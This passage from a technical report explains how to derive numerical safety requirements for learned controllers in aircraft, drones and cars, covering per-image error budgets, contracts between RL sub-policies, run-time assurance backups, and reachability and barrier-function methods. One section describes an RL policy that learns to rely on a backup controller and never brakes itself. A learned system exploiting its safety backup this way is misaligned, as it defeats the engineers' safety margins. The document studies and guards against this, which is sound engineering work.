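The network is part of a system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. The pilots also look for the signs and remain the main safeguard, so the safety assessment classes a faulty or missing warning as "minor", with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers had earlier divided this limit using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard, which allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight for missed signs. An aircraft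 meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai uses half of this, 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is the same step as dividing the drone's limit by its encounter rate, although Pai still labels the result as a limit per taxi operation.

The network examines 12 images in the time available to give a warning. A conventional piece of software then confirms the sign if the network detected it in at least 6 of them, so the system misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is:

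P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images the network misses. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten could therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

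The choice of formula can change whether an allocation meets the limit. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different approximation, the Poisson distribution, and chose 5 detections out of 12 and a miss probability of up to 0.19. According to Pai's formula, that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Testers can only estimate the network's true miss rate from a sample of images. Pai allows the estimate to be wrong by ε = 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a probability of δ = 0.001 that the error is larger. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of images needed:

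n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

The images must be independent and representative of the operating domain. Halving ε would quadruple the number.

The assumption that the network misses signs independently in each image is doubtful. Successive images from a moving camera look alike, so if the network misses a sign in one, it will probably miss it in the next. Pai concedes that the assumption is false, but argues that it is acceptable for setting requirements as long as engineers verify the system with realistic image sequences. On this view, the requirements meet the system's limit by construction.

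Meeting the per-image requirement does not by itself keep the system within its limit on missed signs. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, and the network misses 9.9 per cent of the images of all other signs. Its average miss rate per image is 0.0999, which meets the requirement of 0.1, yet the system misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times its limit. Pai also keeps the limit on missed signs as a separate requirement, and enough tests with real sequences would expose the faded signs. Developers can use the per-image figure as a training target, but only the per-sign figure corresponds to the hazard.

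Pai leaves out false alarms and acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. A network that reported a sign in every image would meet all the limits on missed signs.

### Tracing a lane-keeping requirement

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempted a similar derivation for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane at 31 metres per second. A network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's sideways position, and a conventional controller steers. The main requirements are:

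| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The car stays within a safe area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in sideways position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Network, detection | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910 and precision is above 0.995 |
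| Network, position | The mean squared error of correct detections is below 0.66 metres |

Accuracy is the share of the network's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

Shahbeigi and colleagues begin with a conventional requirement that the detector output the lane positions whenever the markings are visible. This requirement gives a developer no target error rate. They propose a template for the component's requirements that also records the operating conditions, the quantity to measure, its limit, the number of images over which to measure it, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence in the result. They point to a written justification for every link between levels.

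Those justifications have gaps. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that errors may persist from one image to the next, and they use a model in which the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 per image. From this they derive a limit of 0.027 on the probability of an error in each image, which would require an accuracy of 0.973. They then choose an accuracy of 0.889, which allows errors in 11.1 per cent of images instead of 2.7 per cent. They cite "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" for the change but give no calculation. They still use 0.027 to derive the limits on recall and precision, so the requirements for a single network are based on two different error rates.

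The figure of 0.027 is also hard to reproduce. A quantity that grows by 5 per cent per image becomes about 1,000 times larger over 143 images. On the plainest reading, a failure probability that starts at 0.027 could not meet the target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to a later paper, which may explain the figure.

The position requirement has a simpler problem. It applies a limit in metres to a mean squared error, which is in square metres. If the network's position estimate were wrong by 0.8 metres in every image, the mean squared error would be 0.64 square metres and the network would pass, even though the error in every image would exceed the 0.66 metre limit that the requirement is supposed to enforce.

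Meeting these numbers would not ensure that the car stays in its lane, even though an engineer can trace each one back to 10⁻⁸ per hour. In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend adding "satisfaction arguments", which explain why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher one. They criticise an earlier method for using a matrix to connect requirements with design models without giving reasons for the connections. For the drone, a satisfaction argument would contain the subtraction, the division and evidence for each assumption behind them.

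The case study is more persuasive on operating conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operating domain into partial domains, such as sunshine and rain, and attach requirements to each. They start with one partial domain and add others until the set covers all the conditions that affect the network. They also keep a record of the conditions they judge irrelevant, such as air temperature, so that a reviewer can challenge the decision.

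A separate requirement for fog would help with the drone. Suppose its policy loses separation in 1 encounter in 10,000 in clear air and 1 in 100 in fog. If 5 per cent of encounters happen in fog, the average is 0.05 × 10⁻² + 0.95 × 10⁻⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the limit. If the operator then opens a service on a coast where fog affects 20 per cent of encounters, the average rises to 2.1 × 10⁻³, three times the limit. Testing against the fog requirement would have revealed the weakness before the new service opened.

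### From perception to control

Pai and the York researchers worked on networks that recognise things, so their methods need some adjustment for a policy that acts. Dividing the system's limit and converting from hours or flights to encounters both carry over. Pai's explanation of why it makes sense to give a network a failure probability also applies. Even with fixed weights, chance enters through the images the network receives, so its failure probability is the total probability of the images it gets wrong. For a deterministic policy, engineers can instead add up the probabilities of the encounters in which it loses separation. They have to define each encounter to include the wind, the sensor errors and what the other pilot does.

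The further step, from a missed sign to a missed image, does not apply to a policy. Each image has a correct answer, and the network's answer to one image does not affect the next within the short sequence that Pai considers, but a policy's action changes the situation it faces next. Suppose an encounter lasts for 30 decisions. If any wrong decision led to a loss of separation, the limit would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴ / 30, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per decision. If the drone could always recover from half a dozen wrong decisions, a far higher rate would be acceptable. Real encounters contain moments of both kinds, just as the braking car can safely coast at 40 metres but not at 24. The encounter is therefore the smallest unit for which a limit can be derived from the budget, because no single error rate per decision follows from the limit on encounters.

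This requires more testing. With a tolerance of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (half the drone's limit) and the same δ of 0.001, Pai's sample-size formula gives about 31 million encounters instead of 26,393 images. Pai notes that the formula is pessimistic and that other methods can require fewer samples if their assumptions hold.

Control is easier in one respect, because loss of separation is a distance, which a simulator can compute in the same way every time. A concept such as "pedestrian" has no exact definition, and developers rely on people to label examples consistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time.

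### What regulators ask for

In 2024, *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications* concluded that the rules for air transport offered no adequate way to show that an RL application complied with them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since begun to write rules for AI, but its work on RL is less advanced than the rest.

In November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes them as a response to the EU's AI Act and the basis for a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. The specifications cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments when AVweb published its article. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of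 aviation.

EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, starts from Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper on AI. Issue 02, from March 2024, gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA did not extend the guidance to RL until Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 with comments invited by 12 August. The proposed issue also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). A drone that avoids other aircraft without a pilot could fall under both additions.

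An EASA concept paper shows applicants what the agency is likely to ask for, but it is not law. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a personal essay from June 2026 on the opening chapters of the agency's new paper, quotes the paper's statement that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

Industry standards are also unfinished. Two committees, EUROCAE's WG-114 in Europe and SAE's G-34 in the United States, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft. Pai, whose work has informed theirs, reported in 2025 that they had not yet published it. Unlike EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration is first working out what evidence it needs for specific applications and leaving broader standards until later.

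In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that learned behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements", the traditional method of passing requirements down to components. EASA still calls for a clear link between the evidence about an AI system and the aviation safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the boundaries of the operating domain are and whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions and extreme cases.

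These positions are compatible, because engineers can derive the drone policy's limit of 7 × 10⁻⁴ without knowing anything about its weights, but they cannot then divide that limit among the weights as they might divide a conventional program's requirements among its functions. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA treats a precise description of the operating domain as a "proxy" for the missing links. Evaluators cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can check whether it occurred in conditions the developers had declared the system could handle.

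A description of the declared operating domain can supplement a numerical limit but cannot replace it, because a drone could lose separation in one encounter in ten and be inside that domain each time.

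## Dividing the requirement among sub-policies and backup controllers

The limit of 7 × 10⁻⁴ losses of separation per encounter applies to the drone's whole RL component. Developers can split it into several policies that take turns, or add a separate controller that catches the policy's failures. In both designs, how often one part may fail depends on what the other parts do, so engineers have to write down what they may assume about the other parts when designing each one.

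### Contracts between policies

An assume-guarantee contract is a conditional requirement on one part of a system. If the entry conditions hold when the part takes control, it must deliver its exit conditions with at least a stated probability. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, write such contracts for learned policies. Each contract consists of a set of entry states I, a set of exit states F, a time limit T and a probability p:

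P(reach F within T, starting from s) ≥ p, for every s in I

Suppose a delivery drone uses one policy to fly to a tree, a second to get round it, and a third to descend and land. The second policy's contract might be: "If the drone is within 0.5 metres of the first handover point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second, the policy shall bring it to the second handover point within 30 seconds, with a probability of at least 0.983." That probability must hold from the worst entry state, not just on average.

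To combine the contracts, Neary and colleagues build a high-level model that leaves out what happens within each subtask. Its states are the handover points, a goal state and a failure state. Running policy c leads to the next handover with probability p_c and to the failure state with probability 1 − p_c. A "meta-policy" chooses which policy to run at each handover.

The model also gives each policy its target. A solver looks for the smallest total of the probabilities p_c for which some meta-policy reaches the goal often enough. When three policies always run in the same order, the chance of overall success is the product of their probabilities, and the total is smallest when all three are equal. For an overall requirement of 0.95, each policy needs:

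p = 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 0.983

If the second policy reaches only 0.97 however long it trains, the other two each need a success probability of √(0.95/0.97), or about 0.990, which cuts their permitted failure rate from 1.7 to 1.0 per cent. If the second policy reaches only 0.94, this route cannot meet the requirement even if the other two policies are perfect.

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the policies do not fail independently, because each contract holds from every entry state, however the drone got there. But the state has to include everything that affects the next subtask. If a gust that disturbs the drone under the first policy is still blowing when the second takes over, the entry conditions must include the wind.

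Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, prove that if every policy meets its contract, the real system reaches its goal at least as often as the high-level model predicts. They match each route through the model with the real trajectories that make the same handovers, show that those trajectories are together at least as probable as the route, and add up the routes. The theorem has three main conditions:

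- Each policy's exit set lies entirely inside another policy's entry set or does not overlap it at all.
- A policy starts only from one of its entry states and stops as soon as it reaches an exit state.
- If the policy cannot observe the full state, some other mechanism detects that it has reached the exit.

Engineers who use the theorem for safety also have to make any unacceptable event end the run. Otherwise, a drone that clips the tree but still reaches the second handover point counts as a success.

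### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tested the method in simulated labyrinths. The system had to have at least a 0.95 probability of reaching a goal without touching the lava in some rooms. It had 12 policies, each for one part of the labyrinth. In the first version, every action had a 10 per cent chance of producing the effect of a different action.

The solver first chose the shortest route, which needed four policies and went through the lava rooms. The policy for the top lava room had a target of 0.97, but it succeeded only 88 per cent of the time after 500,000 training steps, the maximum allowed for any policy. The algorithm then took 0.88 as that policy's upper limit and solved the problem again. Since the route could no longer reach 0.95, the solver switched to a longer one that avoided the lava. This route used five policies with targets of 0.99 each, and 0.99⁵ is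 about 0.951. After further training, the system met the overall requirement.

In a second version, the policies received only images of their immediate surroundings. The lava policy reached 0.94, the model predicted overall success of 0.91, and the solver changed route again. In a third version, the system had to roll a ball through the labyrinth. It met the requirement after 450,000 training steps, while a single policy trained on the whole task had not met it after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues note that this comparison favours their method, because the single policy had no information about the handover points.

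They also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and reused policies across them. For the fourth labyrinth, they predicted that the system would meet its requirement without training or testing it there.

However, the experiments do not show that the policies met their contracts. The theorem needs a lower bound on the success rate from the worst entry state. Neary and colleagues instead ran each policy 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used the overall success rate. Suppose a policy has ten entry states, and it always succeeds from nine of them but only 90 per cent of the time from the tenth. Its average success rate is 99 per cent, but if the previous policy always finishes in the tenth state, its actual success rate is 90 per cent.

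An estimate from 300 runs can also be too high by chance. A policy with a true success rate of 0.98 has about a 15 per cent chance of scoring 0.99 or better, and five such policies in sequence succeed only 90 per cent of the time. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, but argue that they are good enough for deciding which policy to train next. The model's predictions were close to the measured success rates in the first labyrinth. This supports the model's use there, but it is weak evidence for a safety claim about a new labyrinth, where a policy may take control in different states.

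Splitting the task also requires more tests. If the drone's three policies share the limit of 7 × 10⁻⁴ equally, each may fail about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. Estimating each rate with a tolerance a third as large takes nine times as many tests, according to the formula Pai used.

### When one policy hands over in the wrong state

Suppose the drone's developers define the first policy's exit by position alone, but train the second policy only from a hover. The first policy learns to arrive fast, because that saves time. In a tenth of its successful flights, it reaches the handover point at 3 metres per second. From a hover, the second policy succeeds 98.3 per cent of the time, but from 3 metres per second it succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. Its real success rate is:

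0.9 × 0.983 + 0.1 × 0.70 ≈ 0.955

The whole mission then succeeds about 92 per cent of the time (0.983 × 0.955 × 0.983), although each policy passed its own test at 98.3 per cent. The theorem does not apply here because the first policy's exit set contains fast arrivals that are not in the second policy's entry set.

The developers can add a speed limit to the first policy's exit conditions, which makes its task harder, or train and test the second policy from faster starts. Once the first policy's exit conditions match the second's starting conditions, they can retrain one policy without retesting the others, as long as it still meets its contract. Without a contract, retraining the first policy might change its arrival speeds, and the second policy's test results would then no longer apply.

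### A monitor with a backup controller

The high-level model has a single failure state, which includes both a drone that runs out of time and one that hits a tree. The difference matters for safety. If 5 per cent of missions fail, but a backup controller lands the drone safely in 99 per cent of those, only 5 missions in 10,000 end in a crash.

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, a simple and well-understood one serves as a backup, and a monitor determines when to switch between them. Aerospace engineers use the broader term run-time assurance, which also covers systems that adjust a command instead of replacing it. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this approach in aircraft.

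Each part needs its own requirement:

| Part | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|
| Monitor | It orders a takeover while the backup can still prevent the failure, allowing for sensor error and delay |
| Backup controller | From any state in which it may take over, it avoids the failure and reaches a condition it can maintain |
| Switch | No command from the policy reaches the motors without passing through it |
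| Policy | It needs the backup no more often than the safety calculation allows, and meets in full any requirement that the monitor does not cover |

The backup for the braking car can maintain a standstill. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead use a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude.

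Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three ways to intervene. A switching system carries out a planned manoeuvre and then returns control to the policy. A latched system keeps control for longer, until the aircraft meets specified criteria. A filtering system changes the policy's command slightly, for example to the nearest command that keeps the aircraft within its limits.

Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands:

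command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin that would remain if the backup took over now, and β sets how sharply the system intervenes. If β is 0.1 per metre, the backup contributes 5 per cent of the command when the margin is 30 metres, 37 per cent at 10 metres and all of it at zero. Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts in a state from which the backup works will stay in such states, whatever the pilot commands. The proof applies to their model, which treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind.

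### How much credit the backup earns

With a backup, the drone loses separation only when the policy fails and the backup then fails to prevent the loss. The policy "fails" in an encounter if it would have lost separation on its own. The requirement becomes:

P(policy fails) × P(backup misses | policy fails) ≤ 7 × 10⁻⁴

The backup can miss a policy failure because the monitor reacts too late or not at all, or because the backup's manoeuvre doesn't work. If the backup misses 1 per cent of the policy's failures, the policy can be allowed to fail in up to 7 per cent of encounters (7 × 10⁻⁴ / 0.01 = 0.07), which is a hundred times the limit without a backup.

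The second probability is conditional on the policy having failed, so a general test of the backup does not measure it. Suppose the backup fails in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters, but 19 per cent of the policy's failures come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor. The backup then misses all of those failures and 1 per cent of the rest, or about 20 per cent. The policy's limit drops to 7 × 10⁻⁴ / 0.2 = 3.5 × 10⁻³. If the engineers had assumed 1 per cent and accepted a policy that fails in 7 encounters out of 100, the drone would lose separation in 1.4 per cent of encounters, 20 times its limit.

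Retraining the policy also changes the backup's miss rate. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the policy makes 90 bad turns, all of which the backup catches, and fails another 10 times because of the sensor fault. The backup catches none of these 10 failures, so its miss rate is 10 per cent. The developers then retrain the policy and eliminate 80 of the bad turns. The policy now fails only 20 times, but the backup misses half of those failures. The drone still loses separation 10 times, so the system is no safer, even though the policy fails a fifth as often. Engineers therefore have to measure the backup's miss rate again whenever the policy changes.

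### Shared sensors

Hobbs and colleagues (2022) design the run time assurance to be completely independent of the primary controller. Even with separate software, the two can fail together if they read the same sensors, and the required shared clock is another possible common cause. If the clock stops, both the network and the run time assurance may be unable to determine how old their data are.

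One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type. The drone's policy could use a camera while the monitor uses radio signals from other aircraft. A dirty lens would then no longer affect both, but the monitor could not detect an aircraft without a transmitter. Engineers should therefore count the failures that the policy and monitor still share before claiming credit for independence.

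Another remedy is to add layers. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, a second monitor and a safety pilot back up the run time assurance. The second monitor acts while the aircraft is still well within its safe limits, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The pilot also looks out of the window, so does not depend entirely on the computers' data.

A human backup needs time to react, however. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes a monitor that warns test pilots of a future violation early enough for them to abort the manoeuvre. It uses simulated flights to calibrate the warnings statistically. An alert that arrives too late for the pilot to act should count as a miss, even if it correctly predicts the violation.

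### Needless takeovers

A monitor that intervenes at the slightest doubt will miss few failures, but it will also interrupt the policy when nothing is wrong. Suppose the drone passes harmless traffic once an hour and the monitor takes over in 1 per cent of those passes, causing 0.01 needless takeovers an hour. If there are 0.01 encounters an hour and the policy fails in 7 per cent of them, the backup is needed only 7 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, so there are about 14 needless takeovers for every necessary one.

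Needless takeovers can be dangerous too. If one in 1,000 of them turns the drone into another aircraft's path, they cause 10⁻⁵ losses of separation an hour, which uses up the whole system's limit. The engineers should set a limit on needless takeovers and include the resulting losses in the budget. Blending and filtering make each intervention gentler, but it can still take the drone the wrong way.

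A controller that continues to learn in flight could treat the filter's changes to its commands as an error and learn to counteract them more strongly. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a design that avoided adverse interactions of this general kind while keeping a drone within its flight limits. A policy whose weights stay fixed after training cannot adapt in this way.

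### Policies that learn to rely on the backup

Developers sometimes run the backup during training so that the learner can explore safely. This can teach the policy to rely on the backup. In the braking example, if the backup always stops the car in time and the reward ignores the backup's braking, never braking maximizes the policy's return, which is 0, compared with −1.71 for the policy that stops the car itself.

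If the drone's policy learned the same habit, it would fail in every encounter. A backup that misses 1 per cent of failures would then allow a loss of separation in 1 encounter in 100, about 14 times the limit. Tests with the backup switched on might look good at first, because the chance of no loss in the first 50 encounters would be about 60 per cent.

To discourage the policy from relying on the backup, developers can penalise every takeover and apply the same penalty to the backup's braking as to the policy's own. Engineers still have to simulate the policy with the backup off and check that it stays within its own failure limit, here 7 in 100 encounters. In later tests with the backup on, they can count how often the policy needs it.

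### Flight tests

In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, in 12 tests against simulated opponents, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. An official credited the aircraft's safety trips, which disconnect an experimental controller, with letting the team update the agents and fly them again within hours. A major practical benefit of a backup is that developers can learn from flights with a policy they could not yet trust on its own.

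In 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these dogfights. The programme made 21 test flights. Even if all of them had included dogfights, an agent that needed a takeover in one flight out of eight would have had a 6 per cent chance of completing all 21 without one. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so they do not measure the reliability of one fixed system. Kohler gives no figures for automatic interventions.

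The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which would leave a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

Singletary and colleagues tested their blending system on the same aircraft in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of an RL agent and deliberately tried to break the limits. The team reports success at all 14 test points over five flights, and the system kept the aircraft between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

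The system never commanded more than the 4 g limit, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. In the model, the force cannot overshoot the command, so limiting the command should have been enough. Singletary and colleagues nevertheless state that the system satisfied its constraints in every test. If 4 g is a true safety limit, the system exceeded it, and the engineers should set the command limit lower to leave room for the overshoot.

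RL policies have also operated under run-time assurance in less risky settings. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations of the X-62A in which an RL-trained network flew the aircraft and a safety filter corrected its commands. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used drones to stand in for spacecraft. RL-trained networks controlled the drones, and run-time assurance enforced limits on the drones' position and velocity.

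Two test campaigns in April 2026 extended the work on the X-62A. In one, an AI agent used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company does not say whether it trained the agent by RL. The other campaign included tests of improved safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. The announcement, EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for those rules.

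In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) took an RL controller from simulation to validation in orbit. It controls a spacecraft's attitude, the direction it points. A mistake can turn the solar panels away from the sun or the antenna away from Earth, but the team considers these risks more manageable than those of controlling the craft's path. Before the flight, they ran the controller on the flight processor, then connected it to real hardware while a simulator calculated how the spacecraft would respond to each command.

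Their framework combines run-time assurance with "watchdogs", which monitor activity inside the network for signs that its performance is about to deteriorate. A watchdog could warn of trouble before the spacecraft approaches a limit, while the run-time assurance enforces the limit. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues had not yet injected sensor or actuator faults in their hardware tests. Fault-injection tests could help establish how often a single fault defeats both a policy and its backup, and the backup's credit depends on that frequency.

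## Unsafe regions and forbidden sequences of events

To decide when a monitor must order a takeover, engineers have to work out in which states the backup can still prevent the failure. Once they have marked the states in which it can't, they can also check each of the policy's decisions separately.

### Three sets of states

The failure set contains the states that are themselves unacceptable, such as a collision. The unsafe region contains the failure set and every state from which no action can prevent failure. Researchers call this region a backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines it as the states from which the system will enter the failure set within a given time under some worst-case disturbance, whatever the controller does. A disturbance is any influence the controller does not choose, such as wind or a slippery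 road.

A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set forever. If the set contains no failure states, a controller that always chooses such actions never fails.

Suppose a car's brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, and from any speed v it needs v²/10. For a stationary obstacle, the sets are:

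| Set | States of the car |
|---|---|
| Failure set | The car has hit the obstacle |
| Unsafe region | The car has hit the obstacle or is less than v²/10 metres from it |
| Largest controlled invariant set without failures | The car is at least v²/10 metres from the obstacle |
| A smaller controlled invariant set | The car is parked short of the obstacle |

Apart from the collisions themselves, the unsafe region is the hazard from the STPA analysis.

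A requirement that names only the failure set takes effect too late to prevent failure. When the car is 30 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second, it has not hit anything, so a monitor that checks only for collisions does not intervene. But even with full braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car will hit the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 metres per second. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anyone could detect a fall.

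*Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the states outside the unsafe region form the largest safe controlled invariant set, provided the calculation covers unlimited time. With a short time horizon, the calculation can classify an unsafe state as safe. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 39 metres from an obstacle, hits it after about 3.4 seconds even under full braking, but a calculation that looks only 2 seconds ahead would not include the collision.

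### The boundary for the braking car

A real car needs more than 40 metres. If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow down. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 2 metres, the controller has to allow for that too:

40 + 10 + 2 = 52 metres

On a wet road that limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 3), or about 67 metres, and the total is about 79 metres. A reported distance of 60 metres at this speed is safe on the dry road but unsafe on the wet one, so engineers have to state the operating domain along with the boundary. If the domain includes both roads and the controller cannot tell them apart, the boundary must be 79 metres.

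The component requirement can now refer to single decisions: "Whenever the car is outside the unsafe region, the RL component shall choose a command that keeps it outside." Suppose the road is dry and the policy decides every half-second. If it coasts at a reported 65 metres, the next reading will be about 55 metres, which is acceptable. At 60 metres it has to brake, because coasting would bring the next reading to about 50 metres.

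The sensor's range also limits the safe speed. If the sensor detects obstacles only within 50 metres, a car at 20 metres per second may already be in the unsafe region when an obstacle first appears. The speed must therefore satisfy v²/10 + 0.5v + 2 ≤ 50, which limits it to about 19.5 metres per second. On the wet road, the same calculation gives about 15.5 metres per second. If another component sets the speed, the limit belongs in that component's requirements.

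### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The braking car has a simple formula for its boundary, but most systems do not. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general way to compute one. It starts with a function ℓ(x) that measures the margin in state x and is negative in the failure set. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the obstacle. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur between now and the end time T if the controller does its best and the disturbance is as harmful as possible:

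V(x, t) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ(x(τ)) for τ from t to T

The states with negative values form the unsafe region. The formula uses the smallest margin because, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out, a single violation makes the whole trajectory unsafe.

A solver works backwards from T, where V equals ℓ. At a moment Δt earlier, the value is the smaller of the margin now and the best value the controller can guarantee one step later:

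V(x, t) ≈ min{ℓ(x), max_u min_w V(x + f(x, u, w)Δt, t + Δt)}

Here u is the control, w is the disturbance, and f gives the rate at which each state variable changes. As Δt shrinks to zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V(x, t)} = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

The gradient ∇V lists how much V changes with each state variable. For the car with unlimited time and no disturbance, the solution is V = d − v²/10, where d is the distance and v is the speed. To check this, let b be the braking, between 0 and 5. The distance changes at a rate of −v and the speed at −b, so V changes at a rate of −v + vb/5. This rate is highest at b = 5, where it is zero. The other term, ℓ − V, equals v²/10 and is never negative, so the smaller of the two terms is zero, as the equation requires. At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, V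 is 20, which means the car can stop with 20 metres to spare. At 30 metres and the same speed, V is −10.

If the disturbance can reduce full braking to 3, the solution becomes V = d − v²/6, and the value at 60 metres falls from 20 to about −7.

The meaning of "worst case" depends on whether the disturbance can react to the control. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) defines a state as unsafe if a single disturbance can defeat every possible control. For example, a pedestrian might step left or right, and a car can dodge either way. No single path the pedestrian takes defeats both dodges, so the definition, read literally, counts the state as safe. But if the pedestrian can still change direction after the car starts to swerve, a collision may be unavoidable. The equation above assumes this harsher case, because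 the disturbance responds to the control at every moment.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, reports that it can handle nonlinear systems, disturbances and regions of any shape, but requires a lot of computation. Solvers traditionally compute V at every point of a grid. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a calculation for a self-balancing Segway robot with three state variables and 75 grid points for each, or 421,875 points. At the same resolution, six variables would need about 178 billion points, and the 12 variables for a drone's position, orientation and their rates of change would need about 3 × 10²².

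One way round this is to train a neural network to approximate V, as the tool DeepReach does. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on this tool. An approximate V can have the wrong sign in some states, so *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes how to use samples to recover a region that is safe with a stated probability, though not proven safe in every state.

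### Control barrier functions

Engineers do not always need the largest safe set. With a control barrier function, they propose a function h that is zero or positive on a chosen set, then prove that the controller can always keep the system in that set. In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays in such a set if h never decreases at the boundary. Ames and colleagues use a condition that covers the interior as well. In its simplest form, every state must have some available command for which:

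dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α limits how quickly the system may use up its margin. If the condition always holds, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. More generally, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh.

For the car, take h = d − v²/10 and α = 0.5 per second, and ignore delay and sensor error. Since h changes at a rate of −v + vb/5, the condition requires braking of at least b = 5(1 − 0.5h/v). At 20 metres per second, this gives:

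| Distance | Margin h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

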